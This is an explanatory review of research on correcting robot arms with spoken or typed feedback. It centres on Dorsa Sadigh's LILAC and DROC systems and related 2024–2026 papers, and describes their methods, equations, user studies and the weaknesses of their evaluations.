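# Dorsa Sadigh's research on correcting robots with natural-language feedback

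## What it takes to correct a robot in words

Bystanders can often see a robot's mistake coming. Researchers who study natural-language correction are trying to let a bystander's remark, such as "a bit lower", change what the robot does. Dorsa Sadigh has co-written a series of papers on this with her students and with researchers at Google DeepMind. Stanford University's profile page *Dorsa Sadigh* lists her as an associate professor of computer science and of electrical engineering, on partial leave from June 2025 to May 2027. An unofficial directory entry, LLMpeople's *Dorsa Sadigh*, last reviewed in March 2026, also lists her as a visiting faculty researcher at Google DeepMind. Her biography at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a broader interest in algorithms for agents that learn from people and interact with them.

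*No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a person who watches a robot arm dive towards a glass bowl and knows that an accident is seconds away and how to prevent it. The paper uses this example to show that most instruction-following robots of the early 2020s could not respond to anything a person said while they were working. They took one instruction, then worked alone until they finished or failed.

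A policy is the program or model that chooses a robot's next action from what it observes. A common way to make one is imitation learning, in which people record demonstrations of the task done properly, often by moving the robot's arm through the motions by hand. A model then learns to output the action that the demonstrator took in each situation. If each demonstration carries a label such as "put the book on the shelf", the policy also learns to follow instructions. It does not learn how to respond to a correction such as "no, lower", because no demonstration carries that label.

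Small errors also add up. Once the gripper has drifted a few centimetres from the recorded paths, it is in a situation the demonstrations never covered, and its next action is likely to be even worse. A verbal correction would help most at this point. More demonstrations would also help, but Cui and colleagues estimate that fully autonomous systems need thousands to tens of thousands of them.

### Kinds of correction

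An online correction is something a person says to change a robot's behaviour during a task, such as "higher!" as the robot lifts a full cup over the edge of the sink. A correction after the fact, such as "you left the tap running", comes when the task is over. It can improve a second attempt or a later task, but it comes too late to prevent a mistake such as dropping the cup.

Corrections also differ in what they change. "Take the glasses out before the plates" is a plan-level correction because it changes the order or choice of steps. "Hold it by the handle" is a skill-level correction because it changes how the robot carries out a step. Either kind can come during the task or after it.

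A plan is usually a list of steps that a program can reorder as text, but a skill-level correction has to be converted into centimetres, degrees or speeds, which people seldom supply. Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* that how far "a bit to the left" is may depend on who is speaking.

### What earlier methods required

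People can correct a robot without words by pushing its arm to where it should be or by taking over remotely with a joystick. Sadigh's lab, Stanford ILIAD, worked on physical corrections before verbal ones, and its *Publications* page includes a 2021 paper on learning people's objectives from sequences of physical corrections. Such methods give fine control but are demanding to use. A two-axis joystick can't command all the movements of a seven-joint arm at once, so the user has to keep switching which movements it controls. Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) object in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* that this kind of control typically takes prior expertise and undivided attention. A push is also hard to generalise from because it shows where the arm should have been on one occasion but not why, while "to the left" means much the same in many tasks.

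Broad, Arkin and colleagues had already built a system that took corrections in words while a robot arm was moving (*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, 2017). It relied on a model that Howard, Tellex and Roy had proposed for instructions (*A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators*, 2014). The model infers the most likely set of planning constraints from a sentence, rather than searching through all the actions the sentence might call for. These constraints are goal regions and boundaries between permitted and forbidden states, and a separate planner then looks for a movement that satisfies them.

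This method needs little data because engineers specify in advance every constraint that a correction can express. The robot cannot interpret a remark outside that set. Cui and colleagues call these hand-designed meanings brittle, and add that the method needs a motion planner and full knowledge of how the environment behaves.

Sharma and colleagues kept the planner and replaced the hand-written meanings with a neural network. Their planner looks for movements with a low total cost,

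$$C_R = C_T + C_B,$$

where $C_T$ measures how far the robot is from its goal and $C_B$ penalises collisions and movements beyond the limits of the joints. A correction adds a further term, $C_L$. To produce it, the network takes the sentence, an overhead image of the scene and the position of the gripper, and it outputs two maps. One assigns a cost to every position. The other is a mask that marks where those costs apply.

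The mask also determines how long the correction lasts. If it covers the whole scene, as with "go slower", the system treats the sentence as a constraint and keeps the extra cost until the task ends. If it picks out a path, as with "go to the left of the bottle", the system treats the sentence as an intermediate goal. The planner sets aside the original goal, follows the path, and then returns to the original goal. Because the costs are added together, a user can combine several corrections.

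By Sharma and colleagues' account, the user of this system may speak at any time, and the control loop checks for new feedback at every step. Cui and colleagues nevertheless class it among systems that take corrections only after the task is over. They also object, with more reason, that the planner needs considerable knowledge of its surroundings before it can optimise anything. Two systems that Arthur Bucker and colleagues published in 2022 changed the waypoints of a trajectory directly and needed less prior knowledge but, according to Cui and colleagues, required massive datasets of corrections paired with demonstrations.

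Sadigh's group took a different approach, shared autonomy, in which the person's input and a learned model together determine each robot movement. The person steers with a joystick, and the model determines what a push of the stick does at that moment. The set of movements the stick can produce is called the control space. In LILAC, the system that Cui and colleagues built, a spoken correction changes this space. Since the person does part of the work, the model can learn from far fewer demonstrations, but the person must also keep steering. Sharma and colleagues had already raised that objection to LILA, the 2021 system from Sadigh's lab that LILAC builds on, and their own planner moves the arm by itself between corrections. Which approach is preferable depends a good deal on the user. Someone who operates a wheelchair-mounted arm may want to steer, while someone who has asked a robot to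 clear the table probably doesn't.

### Three uses of a correction

In Sharma and colleagues' system, the added costs last only until the task ends, so a person who says "stay away from the glasses" has to repeat it for the next task. In Sadigh's papers, a robot can use such a correction to change its motion at once, remember it for later tasks, or train on it so that people need to correct the robot less.

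LILAC changes the robot's motion immediately. It began as a workshop paper in May 2022, and the full version appeared in March 2023 at HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. The two lead authors, Yuchen Cui and Siddharth Karamcheti, came from Sadigh's lab, Stanford ILIAD. The lab's *People* page lists Cui as a postdoctoral researcher from 2022 to 2024 and Karamcheti as a doctoral student advised jointly by Sadigh and Percy Liang. Sadigh is the last author, a position usually given to the head of the lab.

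DROC saves what it learns from corrections for use in later tasks. Lihan Zha and colleagues, again with Sadigh as last author, released it as a preprint in November 2023 and published it in May 2024 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. A language model summarises a series of corrections into a short, reusable piece of knowledge, a step known as distillation. When a new task comes up, the system retrieves stored knowledge that fits and adds it to the model's input. DROC depends on in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to the text in its current input with no change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). A lesson therefore affects the model only while its text is in the input.

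Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Two papers at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2024 used it to train models on corrections. Language Model Predictive Control, by Liang and colleagues, takes a language model that writes robot code and fine-tunes it on records of people teaching robots through a chat window. Sadigh is one of sixteen "advising leads" among the paper's fifty authors, so her part is harder to identify than in the other paper, RT-H, where she is the last author and her doctoral student Suneel Belkhale is the first. RT-H uses a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Before each movement, the model predicts a short phrase such as "move arm forward", which a person can correct.

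All four papers came out within about sixteen months and use different robots and different kinds of model, so they are better read as parallel attempts than as successive versions of one system. A robot can also use the same correction in more than one way. *Yell At Your Robot*, by other researchers at the same July 2024 conference, describes a robot that responds to a correction immediately and later trains on it.

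### Questions for judging a system

Papers in this field tend to report a success rate, which can mean very different things depending on who gave the corrections. People who built a system know which phrasings work, and outsiders do not. Cui and colleagues themselves recorded the example corrections that LILAC learned from, but they tested it with twelve university students, only four of whom had operated a robot remotely before.

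Outside participants may also be told what to teach. In a more recent experiment, *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections that updated the robot's learned reward, its measure of good behaviour, in real time. The researchers chose beforehand which preference each participant would teach, for instance that the robot should avoid electronics when carrying coffee. This keeps conditions equal and shows whether people can phrase a correction that works, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would have noticed the problem unprompted or known what they wanted.

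The number of corrections matters as much as the final success rate. Without corrections, Sharma and colleagues' planner failed on 6.4% of simulated problems. One sentence from a person fixed 81% of those failures, and a second raised the figure to 93%. Across all problems, success rose from 94% to 99%. Liang and colleagues measure what they call teachability by how few chat turns a robot needs before the person judges the task done. A chat turn is one human message and the robot's response, and the first turn is the original instruction, so a robot that needs no correction scores one. Liang and colleagues let the person decide whether the robot has succeeded, whereas Sharma and colleagues' simulated tests required the gripper to come within 20 pixels of the goal.

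It also matters whether the test was new to the system, and in what respect. Sharma and colleagues trained their network on simulated scenes with four household objects and on sentences generated from templates. On a real arm, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with new wording, and in 4 of 10 with instructions that referred to objects absent from the training data. A claim that a system "generalises" could rest on either result. Neither shows that it can handle a new kind of task, which is what someone teaching a household robot would most want to know.

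Finally, a result depends on what the comparison system was allowed to use. The planner itself scored 0% on the problems behind the 81% figure because the researchers assembled that set from its failures. In a more informative test, they withheld the goal's coordinates and described it only in words, and success was 29% on the hard problems and 65% on the full set. Much of the original result therefore depended on giving the planner the goal's exact location, so that it needed only a small correction to get around an obstacle. Cui and colleagues were stricter in one respect, since they trained LILAC and both of its rivals on the same demonstrations, but people using the rival systems could not correct them in words once the robot was moving.

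## Changing the motion while the robot moves

LILAC extends a joystick system that Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues described in *LILA* (2021). A LILA user gives one instruction, which the model combines with the arm's current position to determine what the joystick does. After "place the cereal bowl on the tray", one axis of the stick might control the gripper's distance from the bowl and the other its angle to the rim. The instruction is needed because position alone is ambiguous. A person whose gripper is next to a milk jug may want to lift the jug or slide it aside, and two axes can't control both motions. When the researchers left language out, the controller could not complete any task.

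Ten students tried LILA on tasks at a mock breakfast table. It beat both an ordinary joystick and a policy that worked alone, and it needed only half as many demonstrations as that policy. But success dropped steeply at the last stage, where the user had to pour or set something down precisely. The instruction stayed the same throughout, so users could not ask for a different kind of movement when the robot arm drifted off course. Karamcheti and colleagues report that many users still instinctively said things like "a little to the right" and "no, grasp it by the handle!", although the system could not use these corrections.

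### The bookshelf example

Cui and colleagues illustrate what LILAC adds using a task in which the robot picks up a book and inserts it into a shelf, with a few millimetres to spare on either side. The instruction creates a control space in which pressing down on the stick brings the gripper to the book. Once the gripper holds the book, pressing up or left carries it towards the shelf. Small errors build up on the way, so the book arrives at the wrong angle. None of the movements the stick can now produce will straighten it, so a LILA user is stuck.

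When a LILAC user says "tilt down a little bit", pressing left on the stick starts to rotate the gripper. The user levels the book, then presses a button to cancel the correction. This returns the stick to its earlier meaning, so the user can push the book in. Corrections form a stack. Each new one goes on top, the button removes the latest, and the model receives only the top one.

The person uses the stick, not the sentence, to move the arm and set how far it goes, so LILAC does not need to convert "a little bit" into a number of degrees.

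### How a sentence changes the joystick

The model first uses a small neural network to encode the joint angles, the gripper's position and orientation, and the coordinates of every object in the scene as a list of 128 numbers, $h_{\text{state}}$. LILAC therefore needs the objects' locations, but unlike Broad and colleagues' system, it doesn't need a model of how objects behave.

The system replaces the user's latest utterance with the most similar sentence in the training data, and another network encodes that sentence as $h_{\text{language}}$. The network therefore only receives sentences from its training data, even when the user's wording is unusual. However, a request for something new also gets replaced by an old sentence. LILA used the same matching, and in its study the match identified the right task every time for four of the five tasks and 67% of the time for the other, pouring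 into a bowl.

Next comes the gate, a number $\alpha$ that determines whether the model takes the situation into account. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, reads the utterance and chooses the value. "Go left" means the same wherever the arm is, so $\alpha = 0$. "Towards the blue marker" depends on where the marker is, so $\alpha = 1$. The model then computes

$$h_{\text{gated}} = \alpha \cdot h_{\text{state}} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{bias},$$

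where the bias is a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training. When $\alpha = 0$, this list replaces everything the model knows about the scene.

Cui and colleagues considered setting the gate by counting the objects a sentence mentions, but "no, the blue!" refers to an object without naming it. They instead gave GPT-3 a few worked examples, allowing themselves ten minutes to write the prompt. In the 2022 workshop version, *Shared Autonomy for Robotic Manipulation with Language Corrections* by Karamcheti, Palleti and colleagues, GPT-3 could also output 0.5 for sentences that fell in between.

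The model combines the result with the language by scaling and shifting each number, $h_{\text{fused}} = \gamma \cdot h_{\text{gated}} + \beta$, where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from $h_{\text{language}}$. A last network turns $h_{\text{fused}}$ into a table of numbers $B$ with six rows, one for each dimension of movement, and two columns, one for each axis of the stick. A standard procedure, Gram-Schmidt, makes the columns orthonormal: each has length one and they are at right angles, so the two axes never duplicate each other. If $z$ is the position of the stick, the arm's movement is

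$$a = B \cdot z.$$

An invented example shows the effect. Let the six dimensions be forward, left, up, roll, pitch and yaw, where the last three are rotations, and suppose that the shelf is up and to the left. After the original instruction, the model might output

$$B_{\text{shelf}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0.6 & 0\\ 0.8 & 0\\ 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_{\text{tilt}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

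with $B_{\text{shelf}}$ in force before the correction and $B_{\text{tilt}}$ after it. Half a push to the left is $z = (0.5, 0)$. Before the correction it gives $a = (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0, 0)$, a movement up and to the left. The last three rows of $B_{\text{shelf}}$ contain only zeros, so no push of the stick can rotate the book. After "tilt down a little bit", the same half push gives $a = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0)$, which is pure rotation.

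To illustrate the gate's role, suppose $h_{\text{state}}$ has two numbers instead of 128. It is $(0.9, -0.4)$ at the shelf and $(-0.2, 0.7)$ at the table, and the bias is $(0.1, 0.1)$. For an instruction, $\alpha = 1$ and the rest of the model receives different numbers in the two places, so the stick can do different things. For "tilt down", $\alpha = 0$ and the rest of the model receives $(0.1, 0.1)$ in both places.

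### Learning without joystick recordings

The researchers recorded demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, so the data contain six-dimensional movements but no joystick positions. Cui and colleagues get around this by having the model invent them. During training, an extra network compresses each demonstrated movement $a$ into two numbers, and the model tries to rebuild the movement from those numbers and $B$:

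$$z_{\text{compressed}} = \text{Compress}(a), \qquad a_{\text{reconstruct}} = B \cdot z_{\text{compressed}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - a_{\text{reconstruct}} \rVert^2.$$

Two numbers can rebuild the movement only if the columns of $B$ point in the directions that the demonstrator used. Suppose the demonstrator in the invented example moved the book by $(0, 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0, 0)$. The model can rebuild this exactly with $B_{\text{shelf}}$, but with $B_{\text{tilt}}$ it can match only the upward part, which leaves an error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Training therefore moves the model towards $B_{\text{shelf}}$ for that sentence in that place. After training, the researchers discard the compressing network, and the person supplies the two numbers by moving the stick.

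The whole model has 188,000 parameters and trains on a laptop. It learned from 50 demonstrations of complete tasks and a set of corrections that took less than two hours to record. To collect the corrections, the researchers replayed the demonstrations, stopped at random points and demonstrated a correction such as "rotate counterclockwise" from there.

The gate is meant to keep this second set small. Without it, the model would need to see "to the left" demonstrated from many positions to learn that the position doesn't matter. Cui and colleagues argue that the gate reduces this to one demonstration. The reasoning is sound, since the gate removes the position from the calculation, but they did not test LILAC with only the gate removed.

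### The study with twelve students

Each of the twelve students used LILAC, LILA and an imitation-learning policy that took one instruction and then acted on its own. The robot was a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm. The five desk tasks were throwing away crumpled paper, moving a pen to a holder, opening a drawer by its small knob, shelving a book, and watering a plant, with marbles in place of water. Each student did three tasks, twice with each method.

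LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead over the other two methods was statistically significant for grasping the object, carrying it to the target and completing the task, but not for reaching the object. This fits how the system works, because reaching requires the least precision. The students also rated LILAC significantly higher on six of seven survey measures, including ease of use and willingness to use it again.

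In individual attempts at the drawer task, the imitation policy never reached the handle, while LILA and LILAC both reached it but got stuck trying to grip the knob. Only the LILAC user could then ask for a different movement and finish. In attempts at the watering task, the imitation policy knocked the cup over, and LILA reached the cup but could not grasp it. A LILAC user succeeded with two corrections in quick succession, one to grasp the cup and one to line it up for pouring. In the drawer task, the arm also stayed closer to the demonstrated paths under LILAC than under LILA, so the model was more often in situations it had learned from.

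It is less clear what data the two rival systems were trained on. Cui and colleagues first describe the recorded corrections as additional data collected for LILAC, but later state that both rivals trained on exactly the same data as LILAC. The later statement is more explicit, and if it is right, extra data cannot explain LILAC's lead. Even then, LILA differed from LILAC in two ways, because it had no gate and its users could not speak again after the first instruction. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences, though the drawer and watering attempts suggest that being able to speak again mattered a great deal.

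A more serious gap is that nobody in this study used an ordinary joystick, with a button to switch between pairs of axes. Karamcheti and colleagues had included one in their 2022 pilot, where five people did one task each. LILAC clearly beat LILA there, but its success rate was only slightly higher than the ordinary joystick's, and users' opinions were mixed. The researchers point out that three of the five had operated robots before, that everyone had more practice time than in the LILA study, and that the tasks were fairly simple. The ordinary joystick also produced much jerkier input, which they take as a sign of greater effort. These explanations may be right, but the evidence that LILAC is better than an ordinary joystick remains thin.

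### What LILAC gets wrong

LILAC processes each utterance on its own, so it cannot interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that", which refer to something said or done before. Zha and colleagues' DROC uses the interaction history, so it can interpret a remark like "a bit more".

"Tilt" and "rotate" caused a different problem because some students meant the direction as they saw it and others meant it from the robot's point of view. Left and right are reversed for a person facing the robot. The model can't tell which point of view a student intends, but a student who gets the wrong direction can push the stick the other way, which is one advantage of keeping the person in control.

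Some students also abandoned the control space that the instruction had created and did most of the task through corrections, one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues admit that this turned LILAC into a "glorified" version of direct control of the gripper. These students were in effect using the ordinary joystick control that the study left out, with spoken words in place of the button. Single-axis corrections would be slow for a long task such as making tea, and they don't suit movements that need three or more dimensions at once.

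### Correcting policies that move by themselves

LILAC's arm moves only when someone pushes the joystick. A VLA policy moves the robot on its own, but even a small change in camera angle may make it miss its target, and fine-tuning it for every new setting is expensive. In 2026, several groups looked for ways to correct a policy without changing its weights.

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) first asked which failures a sentence could fix. They took two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, fine-tuned on 40 simulated household tasks, and ran them on 90 others. One annotator then sorted the failures by instruction into four modes.

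| Failure mode | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Takes "the middle bowl" to be the one in the middle of the camera image, not of the row |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Picks up a can when asked for the milk |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | Reaches the right object but grasps a few centimetres too high |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | Completes one step and abandons the next |

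Their correction method, CorrectVLA, addresses only execution misalignment. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts it into a dimension (vertical), a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window. The system then adds a small push to whatever the policy does during that window,

$$a_t^{\text{corr}} = a_t + \delta_t,$$

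where $\delta_t$ rises from zero and falls back to zero within the window. "More" means a push of between 50% and 80% of the largest step that the controller allows, a range the researchers set by trial. The policy carries on alone afterwards. This is a correction after the fact, which takes effect on the next attempt. CorrectVLA also has to settle in advance how far to go, which LILAC leaves to the user's hand.

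In simulation, CorrectVLA recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers also tested it on a real arm whose base they had moved, giving one sentence of feedback for each series of trials that failed. Pick-and-place successes rose from 10 in 30 trials to all 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new object. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 in 30, as the researchers had predicted, because the policy never got past the first step.

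The simulated results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers replayed the correction only on attempts that had already failed, and they did not check how many would have succeeded on a second try without it. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave, they also replayed it on all 50 attempts. It fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail. The real-robot results don't have this weakness, since every trial included the correction. But Kwon and colleagues wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unknown whether an ordinary user could judge the size and timing of a correction as well as they did.

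They also gave GPT-5 mini the failure videos and asked it to write the corrections. It recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts at each. They suggest that human corrections are valuable because a person can sense how large the miss was and when it happened, but a test of one small model with a simple prompt is limited evidence for that. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, got much better results by training a model for the task.

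Their model monitors the robot and keeps rewording the instruction given to the frozen policy. To train it, the researchers first had a model describe videos of the robot at work, step by step. GPT-5.4 then wrote 16 variants of each sequence of descriptions. The researchers ran the robot with each variant and trained the guiding model on the ones that raised the success rate. On a task of sorting cubes into baskets with a real arm, the guiding model raised the success rate of MolmoAct2, a VLA policy, from 40.0% to 76.7%. In a trial with π0.5, a person took a correctly sorted cube out of its basket halfway through. The unguided policy put it in the wrong basket. The guiding model detected the change and gave the policy the instruction "put the green block in the blue bin", which it did.

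Guidance can also do harm, so another component predicts whether it will help and, if not, keeps the original instruction. In simulation, a cautious threshold reduced the share of harmful cases in which the system still intervened from 38.9% to 9.3%. Jeong and colleagues guarantee a limit on this share only for situations like those they used to set the threshold.

The two results are compatible because Kwon and colleagues asked an untrained model for distances and times, while Jeong and colleagues trained theirs on what happened when the robot followed its words. Unlike a fixed push, rewording can also change which object the robot goes for, but it cannot produce a skill that the policy lacks. LILAC was built for corrections that the user speaks in the middle of a task, which neither paper tested.

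Chan and Kao (2026), in *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, tested live corrections by keyboard because they consider language poorly suited to fine adjustments in real time. Their policy, π0-FAST, generates each short stretch of movement as a sequence of tokens, with the overall direction first and the fine detail later. When the user presses an arrow key, the system replaces the first few tokens with ones for that direction, and the policy generates the rest. Unlike LILAC's arm, the robot keeps working when the user does nothing.

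Seven users raised the success rate from 10.0% to 72.5% on putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% on swapping objects. The baseline was the policy working alone, so these results show that human help is valuable, but not that keys are better than words. In a separate test, the policy always picked the wrong block for two of the instructions, and steering it towards the right one raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Kwon and colleagues' method could not have fixed that error with a push written in advance, but a person who is watching can keep nudging the arm until it reaches the right block.

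## Keeping the lesson for later tasks

A LILAC user who has cancelled a correction must say it again the next time the same thing goes wrong. DROC, short for Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections, is meant to avoid this repetition. Zha, Cui and colleagues, in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, define the goal as lowering the average number of corrections per task,

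$$\bar J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J_k.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, and $J_k$ is the number of corrections a person gives during task $k$. A robot that needs eight corrections on its first task, three on the second and one on the third has an average of four. A low average is not in itself evidence of a good memory, because the average also falls when a robot understands corrections better and so needs fewer of them, even on the first task.

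### From a correction to a lesson

DROC uses the language model GPT-4 to plan and to interpret corrections, with a different prompt for each job. GPT-4 turns an instruction into a list of steps under one prompt and writes a short program for each step under another. In the paper's main example, the instruction is "put the scissors in the top drawer", and the drawer is closed. The robot plans to pick up the scissors first. It has only one arm, so it could not then open the drawer, and the person interrupts with "You should open the drawer first". The robot makes a new plan and reaches for the drawer, but its gripper misses the handle. The person says "Move a little bit to the right" and then "a bit more", and the robot gets hold of the handle.

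GPT-4 first classifies each correction as plan-level or skill-level. "You should open the drawer first" is plan-level, so GPT-4 receives it with the current step and the original plan, and writes a new plan.

The other two corrections are skill-level, and GPT-4 has to identify what they refer to. From the correction alone, it classifies each one as depending on the last interaction, the initial one or neither. "Keep going" depends on the last interaction, "Now you can continue" on the initial one, and "Move right a little bit" on neither. The system then adds only the relevant part of the history to the prompt for generating new code. Zha and colleagues found that important information gets buried if the model receives the whole history.

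GPT-4 also chooses a reference frame, which determines what a direction is relative to. Zha and colleagues observed that people usually give directions relative to the object. While the robot is opening a drawer, "move forward a bit" means towards the drawer. The prompt therefore includes geometric facts such as which way the front of the drawer faces. The system judges vague distances by the object's size, so "a little bit" can mean less for a pen than for a drawer. The robot runs the new code, and the person keeps correcting it until the step succeeds.

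When a step or plan is complete, GPT-4 reads the interaction history and selects what to save. It first lists the kinds of knowledge that could help with similar tasks, then fills in the details. From the plan-level correction, it can extract the rule that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. From the skill-level corrections, it can extract where to grasp the handle, and from the finished movement, how far to pull. The grasp position might help in a later task, unlike the words "a bit more" that led to it. DROC can also store the user's preferences, such as milk over Coke. DROC files the lessons under the name of the task.

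### Finding the right lesson

DROC can always retrieve lessons that can apply to any task, such as the user's preferences and the robot's limits. For other lessons, it first looks for earlier tasks similar in meaning to the new one. Given the new task "Pick up the spoon" and a list of earlier tasks, GPT-4 selects "Pick up the scissors" and "Pick up the yellow marker" but not "Open the top drawer".

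The system then compares the objects' appearance, because words alone may not identify the right lesson. Suppose the robot has learned to open one drawer that has a knob and another that has a horizontal handle, and now must open a grey drawer with a horizontal handle. Both earlier tasks fit the words "open the bottom drawer", but the grasp for a knob won't work on a handle. The system uses an image model, DINOv2, to convert pictures of the objects into lists of numbers, then compares the lists and retrieves the lesson whose object looks most similar. If the instruction describes the object, as in "white drawer", another model, CLIP, compares those words with the stored images.

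Appearance isn't always enough either. Zha and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks depend on an object's geometry or physical properties. For example, two drawers may look identical even though one is much stiffer.

### What the robot tests measured

Zha and colleagues tested DROC on a Franka Emika Panda, the same type of arm as in the LILAC study. The five skill-level tasks were opening a drawer, putting scissors in a drawer, putting tape in a drawer, picking up an object and hanging a cup on a rack. Each task had three iterations with different objects or positions, and the researchers averaged the results over six rounds of experiments.

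The main comparison was with Code as Policies, a 2022 method in which a language model writes robot code from an instruction and a few worked examples. DROC writes its code the same way, but Code as Policies treats every correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. DROC needed less than half as many corrections as Code as Policies in the first iteration, and few or none after two iterations.

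Zha and colleagues credit the first-iteration result to better handling of corrections, but DROC's memory may also have helped. They tested a version "with no initial history", which implies that the full system started with some. That version needed more corrections at the start than the full system, which is better evidence that stored lessons are useful. Two other versions also did worse than the full system. One gave GPT-4 the whole interaction history instead of the relevant part, which tests whether selecting context helps. The other retrieved lessons without comparing images.

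The cup task tested the image comparison most directly. The robot has to turn over an upright cup before hanging it, but not an upside-down one. On the *DROC* project page, Zha and colleagues report that the upside-down cup took 10 corrections to teach and the upright one took 24. When they then presented a green upside-down cup, the system retrieved the right lesson, but they report that this saved only one correction. On other tasks, the number of corrections saved ranged from one, for picking up a spoon after a pen, to ten, for putting black scissors in a drawer after red ones.

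For plan-level corrections, the researchers taught a lesson on one task and tested it on another. The comparison system handled corrections the same way but retrieved whole saved plans instead of distilled lessons, so any difference on the second task comes from what each system stored and retrieved. The table gives the average number of corrections on the second task, with one example of each kind of lesson.

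| Kind of lesson | Example | DROC | Saved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preferences | Stationery goes in the white drawer: learned with scissors, tested on clearing a table | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feasibility | The robot has one hand: learned while heating milk, tested on slicing a carrot | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Similar clothes go together: learned with shoes, tested on sorting clothes | 0 | 1.5 |
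| Scene information | The white shelf is full: learned with a book, tested on a DVD | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A saved plan for heating milk contains no useful steps for slicing a carrot, but the rule about having one hand applies to both tasks. This is a good argument for distillation, and the results support it. The sample is small, though, with only three trials for each pair of tasks. Only two pairs involved preferences, so averages of 0.5 and 1 corrections per trial probably correspond to totals of three and six.

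Three of the authors gave all the skill-level corrections, with one person assigned to each task to keep the corrections consistent. The test therefore shows how DROC performs with expert teachers who do not contradict each other.

DROC tracked whether a drawer was open with a written record rather than camera images, because Zha and colleagues had found the open-source vision-language models of the time too sensitive to the camera's viewpoint. GPT-4 kept the record, with entries such as "top drawer(open)", and updated it after each step. If someone closed the drawer between steps, the record would be wrong, and the next plan might be too.

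### Tests with other people's corrections

In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, MEMO, with a version of DROC given the same feedback. The feedback came from 20 people who watched a simulated robot attempt 20 tasks and gave 224 pieces of feedback in total. The researchers then tested both systems on five new tasks with a real robot arm. Each system attempted each task five times, with up to five further corrections per attempt. MEMO succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts, with an average of 1.52 corrections, and DROC succeeded in 15, with an average of 2.76.

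In simulation, with no further corrections, MEMO succeeded 78% of the time. Christie and colleagues give DROC's success rate as 40% in one place and 28% in another. Before the systems had any stored feedback, their success rate was about 30%, so if the lower figure is right, the stored corrections did not help DROC.

MEMO also stores code from successful steps as templates for new code and uses a language model to merge related corrections. On the real arm, a version without merging had 21 successful attempts, only one fewer than the full system, though it needed 2.2 corrections on average. The templates may therefore account for much of MEMO's lead there.

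In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe ARCHITECT, a system that turns each correction into a short rule or piece of code. It gives the model the whole collection before every task, so it needs no retrieval. Six people taught it to stand a cup upright on a table, then a box on a shelf. Lessons from the first task reduced the average number of requests for correction from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. When the researchers allowed no corrections on the second task, the robot succeeded for four of the six people with the lessons and for none without them.

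The two people for whom it still failed had each given only one correction on the first task. Chen and colleagues explain that a grasp that happens to succeed prompts no correction, so the robot may have no lesson to use when a similar grasp fails later. They also retested Code as Policies, which failed all ten attempts to close a drawer, while ARCHITECT succeeded in nine. But ARCHITECT had received up to five expert corrections beforehand, and Code as Policies had received none.

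### Wrong and outdated lessons

Zha and colleagues do not explain how DROC would detect a mistaken lesson, remove an outdated one or choose between two that conflict. DROC can change a constraint after a correction, but someone has to notice the problem and correct the robot. A lesson such as "The white shelf is full" becomes outdated when someone takes a book away. A mistaken rule about the robot itself could do more damage, because DROC can retrieve it for any task.

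This is a general problem for robots with memories. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) warns that an entry that was correct when written can later be wrong. Keeping every record makes the memory slow to search, but deleting records too early loses information the robot may still need.

MEMO deals with part of the problem by discarding corrections that conflict with code that has worked when it merges them. Merging also removes irrelevant advice that the system might otherwise retrieve by mistake. On the simulated task of pouring from a can, it raised the success rate from 40% to 100%. Checking corrections against working code suits skills better than preferences, because code that puts scissors in the white drawer can still work after the family decides to keep them somewhere else.

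Another approach is to track whether each lesson helps. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a language model acts as a "memory curator" for lessons from a robot's failures. It receives counts of how often the system has retrieved each lesson and how often the attempt then succeeded. It can merge duplicates and resolve a contradiction when one lesson is clearly wrong. The counts are useful but imperfect evidence, since a robot may succeed at an easy task despite a bad lesson.

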